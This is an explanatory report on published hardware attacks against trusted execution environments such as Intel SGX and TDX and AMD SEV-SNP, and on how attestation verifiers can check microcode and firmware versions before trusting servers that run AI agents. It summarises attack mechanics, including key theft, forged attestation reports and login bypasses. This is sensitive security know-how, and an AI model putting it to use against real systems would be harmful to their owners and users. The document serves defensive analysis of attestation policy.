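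The researchers reported Foreshadow to Intel in January 2018. Intel then found that the flaw reached well beyond SGX and let a virtual machine read the memory of others on the same server. Part of the repair is microcode that empties the cache when an enclave stops. This isn't enough if the machine uses hyper-threading, Intel's technique for running two threads on one core, because the second thread can read the shared cache while the enclave is still running. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues write in *SGX.Fail*, a survey of attacks on SGX, that a vulnerable machine therefore counts as fully trusted only if it has the new microcode and hyper-threading is switched off.

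### CacheOut and the fill buffers

When a core needs data that is not in its first-level cache, the data arrives through a fill buffer, a small holding area between that cache and the next. In 2019 researchers disclosed several attacks that read data left in such buffers. The attackers had little control over which data they read. Intel responded with microcode that overwrites the buffers, and operating systems used it whenever the processor switched from one program to another.

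CacheOut, disclosed in January 2020, defeats buffer overwriting by putting the victim's data back into the buffer afterwards. The first-level cache holds only 32 kilobytes, so an attacker can fill it with other data and force the victim's data out. If the victim has changed that data, the processor has to save it to a lower level, and it can pass through a fill buffer on the way. The attacker reads it there with an older technique that aborts a memory transaction at the right moment. Intel's November 2019 fix for that technique proved insufficient.

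Against SGX, CacheOut uses the same page swapping as Foreshadow, which lets the attacker choose which bytes to read. The enclave can be idle throughout, so no precaution in its code helps, not even making its memory accesses independent of secrets.

### ÆPIC Leak and the interrupt controller

The ÆPIC Leak flaw does not involve transient execution. In *ÆPIC Leak*, Borrello, Kogler and colleagues sorted known processor flaws into the categories programmers use for software bugs. One category is improper initialisation, in which a program reads newly reserved memory before writing to it and so sees data left by the previous user. Researchers had found transient flaws of this type but no ordinary ones, so the team looked for one by scanning the addresses through which software communicates with devices. The scan took three to four hours per machine.

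On some Intel processors, reading the address region of the APIC, the component that distributes interrupts among the cores, could return other programs' data. Each APIC register has 16 bytes of address space, but only the first four have defined content. Reading the other twelve should return nothing of interest, but the processor returned old contents of a queue between its second- and third-level caches, including unencrypted enclave data.

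A normal read returns the secret, so the attacker doesn't have to mislead a prediction or time a cache. The flaw exposes only 48 of every 128 bytes, or 37.5% of a page. This was enough in practice because the same secret also passes through the processor's registers, and the attacker can make the processor save those registers to memory. Borrello and colleagues read enclave memory at about 335 bytes per second with 92% accuracy. They recovered 94 of 100 test keys for the AES cipher, in 1.35 seconds on average, and also extracted Intel's attestation key.

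Only software with administrator rights can read these registers. On an ordinary computer, an administrator can read every program's memory anyway, so the flaw matters almost only for TEEs. It also affects processors that Intel built to resist Meltdown and Foreshadow. Switching off hyper-threading slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

Borrello and colleagues tested possible repairs. A newer operating mode of the interrupt controller closes the affected region without reducing speed, and they suggested that microcode could enforce this mode. Emptying all caches whenever an enclave stops also works if hyper-threading is off, but it took about 320,000 cycles each time, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond at 3 billion cycles per second.

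### Downfall and the vector registers

A vector register holds several values so that one instruction can process them all at once. Encryption and video software use these registers heavily. Intel's Gather instruction fills a vector register with values from scattered places in memory. *Downfall* (Moghimi, 2023) showed that Gather can transiently pass on old contents of the internal vector registers, which may belong to another program. The paper describes leaks between users, virtual machines and TEEs, including the theft of cryptographic keys.

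Two threads on the same core share the buffer involved, so hyper-threading makes the attack easier. TechRepublic's *Downfall Vulnerability Affects Millions of Intel CPUs With Strong Data Leak Impact* reports that turning hyper-threading off gives only partial protection and slows the processor by about 30%. Moghimi told Intel about the flaw in August 2022, and Intel released the microcode fix a year later. Until then, there was no published safe version to check for.

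The fix slows software that uses Gather, by up to 50% according to Intel. Larabel (2023) tested it for the hardware site Phoronix in *Initial Benchmarks Of The Intel Downfall Mitigation Performance Impact*. KitGuru's *Intel CPU vulnerability Downfall discovered, microcode fix available* reports that in these tests a server with two Xeon Platinum 8380 processors lost about 6% of its performance, and a Core i7-1165G7 lost between 11% and 39%.

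Because of this slowdown, Intel included a way to switch the fix off. CNX Software's *Intel Downfall Gather Data Sampling vulnerability impacts AVX2 AVX-512 workloads* (2023) quotes Intel as expecting many customers to do so, through the operating system or the hypervisor. Moghimi advises against it, because processors also use vector registers for common operations in software that contains no vector instructions of its own. An attacker targeting a TEE may control the operating system or hypervisor, and could use the same switch. Unless the processor locks the switch or the attestation report includes its setting, a verifier could see the right microcode version on a machine whose owner has disabled the fix.

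### From leaked memory to a forged report

*SGAxe*, which extends CacheOut, demonstrates every step from a memory leak to a forged attestation. Van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin used a Core i9-9900K with Intel's newest microcode and quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports. The processor had hardware protection against Meltdown, Foreshadow and the 2019 buffer attacks. Before starting, the researchers checked the machine with Intel's attestation service, which reported that the enclave was trusted.

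CacheOut depends on memory transactions, which operating systems had disabled on the type of machine tested. The researchers changed one setting to enable them again, and an attacker who controls the operating system can do the same. Intel considered enabling transactions safe for SGX because its microcode aborted them during enclave operations.

Like the SgxPectre team, the researchers targeted the seal key that protects the attestation key on disk, and withheld memory pages to stop the quoting enclave before it erased the seal key. Intel had recently hardened the enclave against another attack, Load Value Injection, by routing every function return through one shared routine, which gave the researchers a convenient place to stop the enclave. They never let it resume, so none of its own defences could run.

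CacheOut then recovered the contents of the enclave's memory, with some errors. AES expands a key into a series of round keys, 176 bytes in all, and over five attempts CacheOut recovered an average of 148.6 bytes (84%) correctly. The researchers didn't know which bytes were wrong, but each byte of a round key follows from two others by a fixed rule, so they could discard inconsistent values. One complete round key is enough to calculate all the others, including the original key. The calculation took seconds on a laptop.

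With the seal key, the researchers decrypted the file on disk and obtained the attestation key. They then took the published source code of the quoting enclave and removed the check it makes before signing, so that their version would sign anything. In their forged report, they put the words "This enclave should not be trusted" in the field for the enclave's measurement and a nursery rhyme in the field for the enclave's own data. Intel's service returned "OK" in a response signed with Intel's own key.

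They also moved the stolen key to a second computer, which had been failing attestation because of a known flaw in its graphics unit. The second computer then passed with the flaw still present, because Intel's service identified it as the first machine.

Another weakness was the delay between public disclosure and the microcode update. The researchers told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019, and the first results on SGX became public on 27 January 2020. Intel scheduled the update for 9 June. For more than four months, the flaw was public while the attestation service still accepted vulnerable machines. A routine version check would not have suspended any agents during that time, so the people responsible would have had to act on the published research.

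### Why one stolen key harms other people

An attacker with an attestation key from one compromised machine can run a fake enclave on any computer and deceive people who have never used the compromised machine. If a customer checks the fake enclave's report and then sends the enclave an AI agent's passwords, the attacker gets them.

SGX's group signatures made the theft of an attestation key worse in their fully anonymous mode, because a single group contained millions of processors. The default mode was safer because it let a service notice that several reports came from the same machine. Intel could revoke a stolen key only if it learned of the theft.

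Van Schaik and colleagues worked through the consequences for two services, without attacking either. Town Crier supplied blockchain programs with data from websites, and its designers proposed querying several enclaves and taking a majority vote in case one failed. Because the signatures were anonymous, an attacker could imitate all the voters with a single stolen key. The messaging service Signal planned to compare users' address books with its list of members inside an enclave, so that its own staff couldn't see them. A dishonest operator with a stolen key could convince every user's phone that the correct code was running, and read the address books. Users couldn't prevent this by installing an update, because their phones had no SGX processor to fix.

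*SGX.Fail* describes a demonstration on Secret Network, the blockchain whose developers later built SecretVM. The network relied on one master secret and stored a copy in the enclave of each newly registered server. The researchers registered a server that was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak but still passed attestation because Intel had not yet completed TCB recovery for the flaw. They extracted the master secret, which could decrypt the private data of every program on the network, and for ethical reasons tested it only on their own transactions. The network later excluded vulnerable servers, but this couldn't protect past transactions if anyone else had already copied the secret.

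Intel has since closed the attestation service that used group signatures, which limits what an attacker can do with a single stolen key. But an attacker still needs only one key that the verifier accepts, and doesn't have to find a software flaw to get it, since researchers have also taken keys with hardware probes.

### Attacks that change a value

All four leaks let an attacker read data. Load Value Injection and Plundervolt first change data, though usually still to obtain a secret.

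Load Value Injection, published in 2020, uses the leaky buffers to feed data into an enclave rather than to read data from it. The attacker places a chosen value in a buffer and causes one of the enclave's reads to fail. The enclave transiently receives the attacker's value in place of its own data. If its next instructions use that value as an address, they read from a location the attacker chose and leave a trace in the cache. The processor later discards the work, so the enclave's final results remain correct.

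Like Spectre, this attack needs suitable instructions in the enclave. The main remedy is also similar, with developers recompiling the enclave to add LFENCE instructions. Microcode for other buffer leaks may partly help, but *SGX.Fail* warns that Intel has issued no statement that developers can rely on.

Intel's attestation service could not check whether a developer had done this, so its newer version returned the status SW_HARDENING_NEEDED for nearly every Intel machine then available and left the decision to the customer. The older version returned "OK" instead. Van Schaik and colleagues note that Signal's software treated the warning as equivalent to "OK". That is reasonable for a customer who knows the measured code is a hardened build, but it makes the status useless for telling good machines from bad ones.

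Plundervolt, published in 2019, corrupts the results of an enclave's calculations. Some Intel processors let the operating system lower their voltage to save power. If the voltage falls too far, certain calculations go wrong. An attacker can cause such errors while an enclave encrypts data with AES, then work out the key by comparing faulty outputs with correct ones. Vendors usually don't promise to resist attacks that tamper with a chip's voltage, but this one needs only software, and Intel issued microcode that disables the voltage controls.

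### How often microcode was enough

The table compares the six attacks. The remedies for the older five follow *SGX.Fail*, which lists what each machine needs to be fully trusted. A dash means the works discussed above report no measured cost for that remedy.

| Attack | What the attacker obtains | Does hyper-threading matter? | Remedy | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Enclave memory and saved registers, through the first-level cache | Yes, it must be off | Microcode and a firmware setting | — |
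| Plundervolt (2019) | AES keys, from faulty results | No | Microcode, with voltage controls disabled | — |
| CacheOut (2020) | Enclave memory, through the fill buffers | SGAxe used the second thread | Microcode | — |
| Load Value Injection (2020) | Enclave memory, after injecting a false value | Switching it off may help in part | Recompiled enclave code | — |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Parts of enclave memory and registers, through the interrupt controller | The attack is slower without it | Microcode, with hyper-threading off | — |
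| Downfall (2023) | Contents of vector registers | Switching it off helps only in part | Microcode, which owners can disable | 6% on a Xeon server, 11–39% on a Core i7 |

Microcode alone stopped two of the six attacks, CacheOut and Downfall, and it stopped Downfall only if nobody switched the fix off. Foreshadow, Plundervolt and ÆPIC Leak also required a particular setting. Load Value Injection required new enclave code. Six well-known attacks are not a representative sample, but they show that a verifier who checks only the microcode version can accept a vulnerable machine.

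A verifier can do better by also requiring the right settings. SGX attestation reports whether hyper-threading is on, and Intel's service had a separate status for machines that needed a configuration change. Checking the settings would cover the three attacks that depend on one. For Load Value Injection, the verifier would have to check the enclave's measurement against that of a build known to contain the fix.

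### Which processors are still vulnerable

These results are several years old, and Intel has issued microcode or other guidance for all six attacks. But the vulnerable processors still need those updates every time they start.

| Attack | Intel processors found vulnerable | Later or other processors found not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Skylake to Coffee Lake (2015–2017) | Coffee Lake Refresh, Ice Lake |
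| CacheOut | Skylake to Whiskey Lake (2015–2019) | Comet Lake, Ice Lake |
| Plundervolt | Skylake to Ice Lake (2015–2021) | Rocket Lake |
| ÆPIC Leak | Ice Lake, Rocket Lake, Alder Lake | Comet Lake, Tiger Lake |
| Downfall | Skylake to Ice Lake and Tiger Lake | Alder Lake, Raptor Lake, Sapphire Rapids |

Ice Lake Xeons are the main concern for a company that rents servers for its agents, because they support SGX and are vulnerable to both ÆPIC Leak and Downfall. Their successor, Sapphire Rapids, is not vulnerable to Downfall. The research on all six attacks predates Intel's current Xeon 6 line, so it does not show whether those processors are vulnerable.

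The table also shows that a processor's immunity to one leak did not reliably predict immunity to the next. Coffee Lake Refresh was protected against Foreshadow but vulnerable to CacheOut, and Ice Lake resisted both but was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. New flaws have continued to appear since Downfall. Intel's list of flaws that require TCB recovery includes a later leak, Register File Data Sampling, and Intel had counted 19 recoveries by May 2025.

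Intel warns in its *Software Security Guidance* that it may omit processors from this list once their servicing period ends, and may not evaluate whether they are protected. The lack of a recorded flaw is therefore no reason to keep an agent running on one of these processors.

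## Flaws in confidential virtual machines

Companies that want to run agents in a TEE will increasingly use confidential virtual machines, because Intel is phasing out SGX. Most attacks on enclaves read data the processor had left in a cache or buffer. Confidential virtual machines also leak data, but several of the more serious attacks on them change what the protected machine does or sabotage the protection while the server starts. Vendors have fixed some of these flaws in microcode and others in separate security firmware.

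### What changes when a TEE protects a whole machine

The guest operating system in a confidential virtual machine includes a login service and the tools that grant administrator rights. An attacker who can interfere with any of this code may be able to gain access. Much of it is identical on other Linux servers, so the attacker can study it beforehand.

The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and on which core, can interrupt it at any moment, and assigns its memory pages. Encryption keeps the hypervisor from reading those pages but doesn't stop it from overwriting them. A separate mechanism has to record which pages belong to the guest and block outside access.

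On AMD's chips, a small security processor running firmware that only AMD controls sets up the reverse map table. This table holds the access rules for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, and the hardware checks memory accesses against it. AMD introduced the table with SEV-SNP. The original SEV only encrypted memory, and its successor, SEV-ES, also protected the guest's registers. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) notes that security researchers consider both older versions broken.

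Intel gives the task to the TDX module, software that runs on the main processor in memory the hypervisor cannot reach. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google engineers, found that version 1.5 of the module had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. The module and AMD's security firmware are both part of the TCB, and each has a version number separate from the microcode's.

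### Ciphertext side channels

AMD's memory encryption depends on the address, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But the encryption includes nothing that changes from one write to the next. If a program writes a value, replaces it and later writes it again at the same address, the ciphertext is the same both times. A hypervisor that can read the ciphertext can see the repetition.

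Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and always stores the current bit at the same address, where the surrounding data doesn't change. The hypervisor reads the ciphertexts A, B, B, A, B. It cannot decrypt them, but the bits must be either 01101 or 10010. The same reasoning would reduce a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to two, and the attacker could try both.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) lists several attacks that build on this weakness. CipherLeaks found repetitions in the area where the processor saves a guest's registers, and later work extended the method to other memory. HyperTheft and CipherSteal recovered model weights and users' inputs from neural networks, which an agent's operator would want to protect. Heracles and Relocate-Vote got around the use of addresses in the encryption by using an SEV-SNP function that lets the hypervisor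 move a guest's pages, so that data from different places could be compared at one address. AMD had released mitigations for both by October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Zhang and colleagues point out that guest software can defend itself against ciphertext side channels in general. For example, a program can combine a secret with a fresh random number before each write, so that the ciphertext changes even when the secret doesn't. As with Spectre variant 1, a verifier cannot tell from the microcode version whether a programmer has done this. It would have to recognise the repaired program from the guest's measurement.

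### CacheWarp and lost writes

When a program changes a value, the processor usually updates the copy in its cache and writes the change to main memory later. CacheWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security disclosed in 2023, discards some of these changes. The hypervisor interrupts the guest and uses an instruction that empties the cache without writing its contents to main memory. The guest then continues with the old values from main memory.

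A single lost write can defeat a security check. For example, a login routine might set a result to 0, meaning "accepted", and change it to 1 if the password is wrong. If the second write never reaches memory, the routine will read 0 and let the attacker in. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old value is the guest's own correctly encrypted data. The attacker also doesn't have to read any of the guest's memory.

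CacheWarp worked against all three versions of SEV. Zhang and colleagues report that AMD fixed it on Zen 3 processors with microcode that prevents the hypervisor from changing a particular setting, and that Zen 4 processors already contained a fix.

### StackWarp and the stack pointer

StackWarp, from the same institute, became public in January 2026 and affects newer processors too. It tampers with the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps local variables and return addresses, which record where to continue when a function finishes. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. Programs move this position constantly, so a part of the processor called the stack engine tracks the changes to avoid updating the register at every step.

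Zhang and colleagues found the flaw by changing the processor's configuration settings one after another on one thread of a core while a SEV-SNP guest ran test programs on the other. One undocumented setting, which switches the stack engine on and off, made the guest's functions return to the wrong addresses.

Both threads share this setting, but the processor doesn't synchronise them properly when the setting changes. If the attacker turns the engine off while stack instructions are in progress, those instructions still access memory, but their change to the stack pointer doesn't take effect until the engine is back on. An attacker can therefore prepare a change of a chosen size and release it after the guest has started running on the core. The largest single shift the researchers measured was 640 bytes.

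The paper's password example shows how an attacker can exploit a shift in the stack pointer. A login function calls a checking function, which calls a third function to compare two passwords. The third function returns a nonzero number if the passwords differ, and the checking function converts that to "no". If the stack pointer shifts at the right moment, the third function returns directly to the login function, which treats any nonzero number as "yes", so a wrong password opens the account.

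The researchers carried out four complete attacks:

| Goal | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Recover a private RSA key from a faulty signature | 49 of 100 |
| Log in through OpenSSH without the password | 7 of 10 |
| Gain administrator rights through the sudo command | 16 of 20 |
| Run chosen code in the guest's kernel | 10 of 10 |

The last two attacks require the ability to run an ordinary program in the guest, which the OpenSSH attack could provide. None of the failed attempts crashed the virtual machine, so an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 70% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding within three tries (1 − 0.3³). Each OpenSSH attempt took less than eight seconds. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could read any password or key that an agent keeps there.

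Zhang and colleagues found the synchronisation error on every processor they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD's notice, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, published on 15 January 2026, lists the EPYC 7002 series as unaffected, although the researchers marked a Zen 2 processor from that series as vulnerable. AMD probably lists the series as unaffected because the notice concerns SEV-SNP, which those older processors don't support. The same search on an Intel Xeon Gold 6526Y with TDX caused only faults and crashes.

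AMD released microcode for its main server processors in July 2025, about four months after the researchers reported the flaw. CISPA confirms that administrators can load the update on a running system. Those who haven't installed it can switch off the second thread of each core instead. AMD also has a feature that keeps this thread idle while a protected guest runs, and the attestation report includes the feature's status. The researchers couldn't test the feature because Linux's standard hypervisor did not yet support it.

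For the EPYC 7003, 9004 and 9005 series, AMD gives the minimum microcode version that the attestation report should contain, so a verifier can see whether a machine has the fix. Microcode attestation therefore handles StackWarp well on these series, but AMD gives no such value for the 8004 series, which is also affected. Whoever writes the policy shouldn't rely on the vendor's severity score. AMD gave StackWarp 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 on another. It rated the effect on confidentiality as "none", although the researchers had recovered a private key. The score is also lower because the attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but a confidential virtual machine should protect its contents even from someone with those rights.

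### TDXdown and single-stepping

Precise timing makes StackWarp much more reliable. In one test, the researchers interrupted the guest after single instructions and hit the intended point in 92 of 100 trials. Attacks on enclaves have also used this technique, called single-stepping.

Intel built a countermeasure against single-stepping into TDX. TDXdown, a side-channel attack published in 2024, gets around it, and Swidowski and colleagues mention another such attack, TDXploit. They describe the countermeasure as defence in depth, meaning an extra safeguard that the protection does not depend on.

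Getting past this obstacle lets the attacker observe the guest's behaviour precisely again, but this reveals secrets only if the guest runs code that behaves differently depending on them. TDXdown is therefore less serious than StackWarp or Fabricked, which let an attacker take control of a guest. It matters most for programs that handle cryptographic keys carelessly.

### Fabricked and the reverse map table

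Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, prevents AMD's security processor from setting up the reverse map table. The attacker must control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, but needs no physical access to the server and no code inside the victim's machine. SEV-SNP is designed to withstand such an attacker, because a cloud provider may supply its own BIOS.

AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Its routing rules specify which addresses belong to main memory and which belong to devices such as network cards. The security processor sets the rules for memory, and the BIOS sets the rules for devices because those depend on what the manufacturer has attached to the board. The BIOS should then send the security processor a request to lock the rules.

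1. The attacker modifies the BIOS so that it never asks for the lock. The rules for devices remain open to change.
2. Before SEV-SNP starts, the attacker adds a device rule that covers the addresses of the reverse map table.
3. The security processor writes the table's initial contents. Infinity Fabric applies the device rules to these writes before the memory rules, so it sends them to a place where no device answers, and they disappear.
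4. The security processor reports that SEV-SNP has started correctly. In reality, the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there, including permission to change the table itself.

The attacker can then remove the false rule and alter the protection of any page. Schlüter and colleagues demonstrated two ways to use this.

The first attack enables a debugging mode in which the security processor decrypts a guest's memory for the hypervisor. A customer would normally notice this mode in the attestation report, so the attacker enables it after the customer has checked the machine. The setting is a single bit in an encrypted record about the guest. The attacker cannot choose what the record will decrypt to, but changing its ciphertext gives the bit a random value, so each attempt works half the time. This should take two attempts on average, and in 1,006 trials it took an average of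 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The guest could not detect the failed attempts.

The second attack forges an attestation report. The same record contains the guest's measurement, which the security processor calculates only once, when the guest starts. The attacker starts a genuine guest and copies its stored measurement, then starts a manipulated guest and replaces its measurement with the copy. The security processor then uses its genuine key to sign a report containing the false measurement. The attack worked every time. Unlike SGAxe, it does not require stealing an attestation key, so revoking stolen keys would not prevent it.

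Repeated attestation might reveal the debugging mode if the attacker left it on. But the attacker could presumably restore the original record before each check, and could also forge the report.

The researchers tested one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They had no suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and didn't try the attack on rented cloud servers because faulty firmware could have disabled the machines. AMD has released fixes for server processors of all three generations, although its summary of the flaw mentions only "some Zen 5-based products".

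Schlüter and colleagues identify two causes. The security processor's firmware never checked whether the BIOS had locked the rules, a programming error that AMD could correct. The other cause is the order in which Infinity Fabric applies its rules to the security processor's writes. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a hardware bug, a deliberate choice or a signal lost in transit, so they couldn't tell whether a complete fix would need a new processor. They argue that the lock is enough to stop Fabricked if the firmware also rechecks the routing rules after locking them.

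The table of fixes in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists "N/A" under microcode for every affected server processor. AMD fixed the flaw in platform firmware, which it released for its main server lines between 26 November and 15 December 2025. A server could therefore attest to the newest microcode and still be vulnerable to Fabricked.

A verifier can detect the fix by checking the SNP firmware version, which is a different field of the report. AMD requires at least version 5 on the EPYC 9005 series, for example. The demonstrated forgery replaced the guest's measurement but not this version, so a verifier that required the right minimum version would have rejected the machine. Google Cloud told customers in its *Security bulletins* on 14 April 2026, the day of AMD's announcement, that it had already applied the mitigation to its servers.

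### Live migration in TDX

Cloud providers move running virtual machines from one server to another so that they can repair or update the first. For an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor copies the memory. Moving a confidential virtual machine is much more complicated because neither server's hypervisor may read its contents.

When a TDX guest is moved between servers, the module on the first server encrypts the guest's memory and settings, and the module on the second imports them. Each server also runs a small protected helper machine. The two helpers check security versions and other properties against a policy, then exchange the encryption keys. The guest doesn't take part in the move and isn't notified of it.

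Google and Intel engineers examined this feature together over five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The most serious flaw they found, CVE-2025-30513, occurs while the second module is importing the guest's fixed settings, which include whether the host may debug the guest. The host can change these settings after the module checks them but before they are used. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. SecurityWeek quotes the Google team as saying that a host could turn a guest that permits migration into one that permits debugging.

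The host could then read the guest's entire decrypted memory. A migration can happen at any point in a guest's life, including after the customer has checked an attestation report and sent the guest its secrets. The attacker might not need a second server, since Swidowski and colleagues note that both halves of a migration can technically happen on one.

Intel (2026) disclosed the flaw on 10 February 2026 with a severity score of 8.4 out of 10. It affected fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 line. The fix is a new TDX module, version 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 depending on the processor. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

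The same review found four flaws that could leak the TDX module's own confidential memory. Intel attributes one of them to transient execution and fixes it in the same firmware update. Even a Spectre-type flaw can therefore be fixed without changing the microcode version.

Intel and Microsoft had previously reviewed version 1.5 over four months. They examined 29 possible lines of attack, focusing particularly on live migration and two other new features. But the migration flaw was present in the latest production release when Google's engineers began their work. An operator who doesn't need live migration would be safer without it, provided a verifier can confirm from the guest's attested settings that migration is off.

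### Which version a verifier has to check

The table covers the flaws that let a host read or alter a guest's data. It omits TDXdown because TDXdown only helps with other attacks. A dash means the works discussed above give no success rate.

| Flaw | Where the error lies | Processors | Success rate | Remedy | What the verifier has to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext side channels | Design of the memory encryption | AMD with SEV-SNP | — | Changes to guest software | Guest's measurement |
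| CacheWarp (2023) | Processor | AMD Zen 3 | — | Microcode | Microcode version |
| StackWarp (2026) | Processor | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | 49% to 100%, depending on the target | Microcode | Microcode version |
| Fabricked (2026) | Security firmware, possibly also hardware | AMD Zen 5 in tests, fixes for Zen 3 to Zen 5 | 100% for forged reports | Platform firmware | SNP firmware version |
| TDX migration flaw (2026) | TDX module | Fourth-generation Xeon to Xeon 6 | — | New TDX module | TDX module version |

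CacheWarp and StackWarp are microarchitectural flaws, meaning they arise from the processor's internal workings. Microcode could stop both by blocking access to a setting. In the migration flaw, the processor correctly carried out faulty instructions from the TDX module, so there was nothing for microcode to repair. The same is true of the missing check that made Fabricked possible.

Two further attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, both let a malicious host read a guest's data. Mior can also change the guest's memory and fake its attestation report, if the attacker controls the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. AMD again lists two kinds of fix, new SEV firmware for Mior and new microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. A verifier that checked only microcode could detect a machine without the Skyfall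 fix but not one open to Mior.

The proposal to suspend agents on vulnerable machines therefore has to cover the whole TCB. This doesn't require new hardware, since AMD's reports already have separate fields for microcode and SNP firmware, and TDX reports include the TDX module's security version. The verifier needs an up-to-date minimum version for each component and has to suspend the agents if any component is older than its minimum.

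### Intel's comparison with AMD

Most of the attacks above concern AMD, and Intel has used this in its marketing. Writing for Intel's product security group in *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) says that in Intel products released since early 2023, outsiders had found only one hardware side-channel flaw that required an update to an existing mitigation. He counts ten externally discovered hardware flaws in AMD's newest platforms over the same period. He discusses five AMD flaws, including StackWarp, RMPocalypse and a flaw in how AMD checks microcode signatures. RMPocalypse is an earlier attack by two of the Fabricked researchers that also corrupts the reverse map table.

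These are real flaws, but the comparison favours Intel. Intel's count covers only side channels that required a particular kind of update, while AMD's covers hardware flaws in general. Intel also counts only flaws that outsiders found, and its own researchers found all 21 of the hardware flaws it fixed in 2024.

More importantly, Bryant leaves out flaws in confidential computing firmware. His article appeared on 28 May 2026, less than four months after Intel disclosed the migration flaw in TDX. Google's engineers found that flaw, which affected the current Xeon 6 line and gave the host full access to a guest. If an agent's passwords leak, the harm to the customer is much the same whether the flaw was in hardware or firmware.

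AMD's design has also been easier for researchers to examine than Intel's. AMD had published documentation and source code for much of the firmware involved. Fabricked reports that analysing Intel's processors was infeasible because Intel's mechanism for checking the configuration is proprietary and undocumented.

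## How an attestation report shows the microcode version

A verifier that sets a minimum version for each component has to learn which versions a machine runs, and it can't rely on the machine's owner for this. Intel and AMD both put the version numbers into signed data and make a signing key depend on them.

Intel's attestation uses the security version number (SVN) rather than the full microcode revision that an administrator sees, such as 0x2b000670 on a fourth-generation Xeon. The SVN rises only with security fixes, so several microcode revisions can share one SVN.

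### Intel's certificate and its seventeen numbers

An Intel processor combines the SVNs of up to 16 components into a 16-byte value called CPUSVN. In a sample from Intel's documentation, seven of the 16 SVNs are above zero. Two of those are for microcode, one for the update that the BIOS loads early and one for the update that the operating system loads later. The others include SVNs for parts of the BIOS and for the program that loads the TDX module.

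A seventeenth number gives the version of the provisioning certification enclave, a small enclave written by Intel that certifies the attestation key using its own key, the provisioning certification key. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key, which contains all seventeen numbers and an identifier for the type of processor and platform. A verifier follows the signatures from the report to the attestation key, then to the provisioning certification key, and finally to Intel.

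Intel issues a separate certificate for each TCB level, which is a particular combination of the seventeen numbers. When a machine's operator requests a certificate, Intel's service returns the one for the highest level that the machine's installed updates satisfy.

### The signed list of TCB levels

The certificate contains version numbers but not their security status. To find the status, the verifier downloads a list that Intel signs for each type of processor. The list gives the TCB levels from newest to oldest, each with a status and, where relevant, the identifiers of the security advisories the status is based on.

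The verifier checks the levels in order from the top of the list. If all sixteen component numbers and the enclave version in the certificate are at least as high as the level's, the machine gets that level's status. If any is lower, the verifier moves to the next level. A machine that matches no level is unsupported.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has every fix that the list enforces |
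| SWHardeningNeeded | The machine is up to date, but the enclave's own code may need protection |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The machine is up to date, but a setting may have to change |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of the above |
| OutOfDate | Fixes are missing |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | Fixes are missing and a setting may have to change |
| Revoked | Nobody should trust the machine |

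TDX adds as many as sixteen more numbers from the report itself, covering the TDX module and any microcode loaded late for TDX. For newer modules, the verifier also looks up the module's version in a separate list. The quoting enclave, which signs reports, has its own list. In Intel's sample, version 6 of that enclave is up to date, and versions 1, 2, 4 and 5 are not.

A machine can therefore be out of date even when its microcode is current. In Intel's sample list, the two TCB levels have the same microcode numbers and differ only in the version of the provisioning certification enclave, which is 11 in one and 5 in the other.

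Intel distinguishes the attestation result from the decision to trust a machine. It says a customer may choose to accept a machine that lacks only fixes for very minor flaws, and bear the risk. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, makes a similar distinction in its general model of attestation. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier in that model appraises the evidence and a "relying party" acts on the result. For an AI agent, the relying party is whoever can withhold its keys. Google tells its cloud customers that they can delegate the verification but must take responsibility for the decision.

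Someone or something must act on the attestation result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, points out that a verifier does nothing for security if it only records results in a log that nobody reads.

### An example with four components

Suppose a processor has only four numbers to compare, and a server's certificate shows early microcode 12, late microcode 12, BIOS component 5 and provisioning enclave 13. These figures are invented, but the comparison follows Intel's rules.

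The verifier has this list:

| Level | Early microcode | Late microcode | BIOS component | Provisioning enclave | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 13 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 13 | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 11 | OutOfDate |

The server meets every number in level 1, so it is up to date and the agents on it keep running.

A researcher then discovers a new flaw. Intel fixes it in microcode with security version 13, publishes an advisory and issues a new list:

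| Level | Early microcode | Late microcode | BIOS component | Provisioning enclave | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 13 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 13 | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 13 | OutOfDate |

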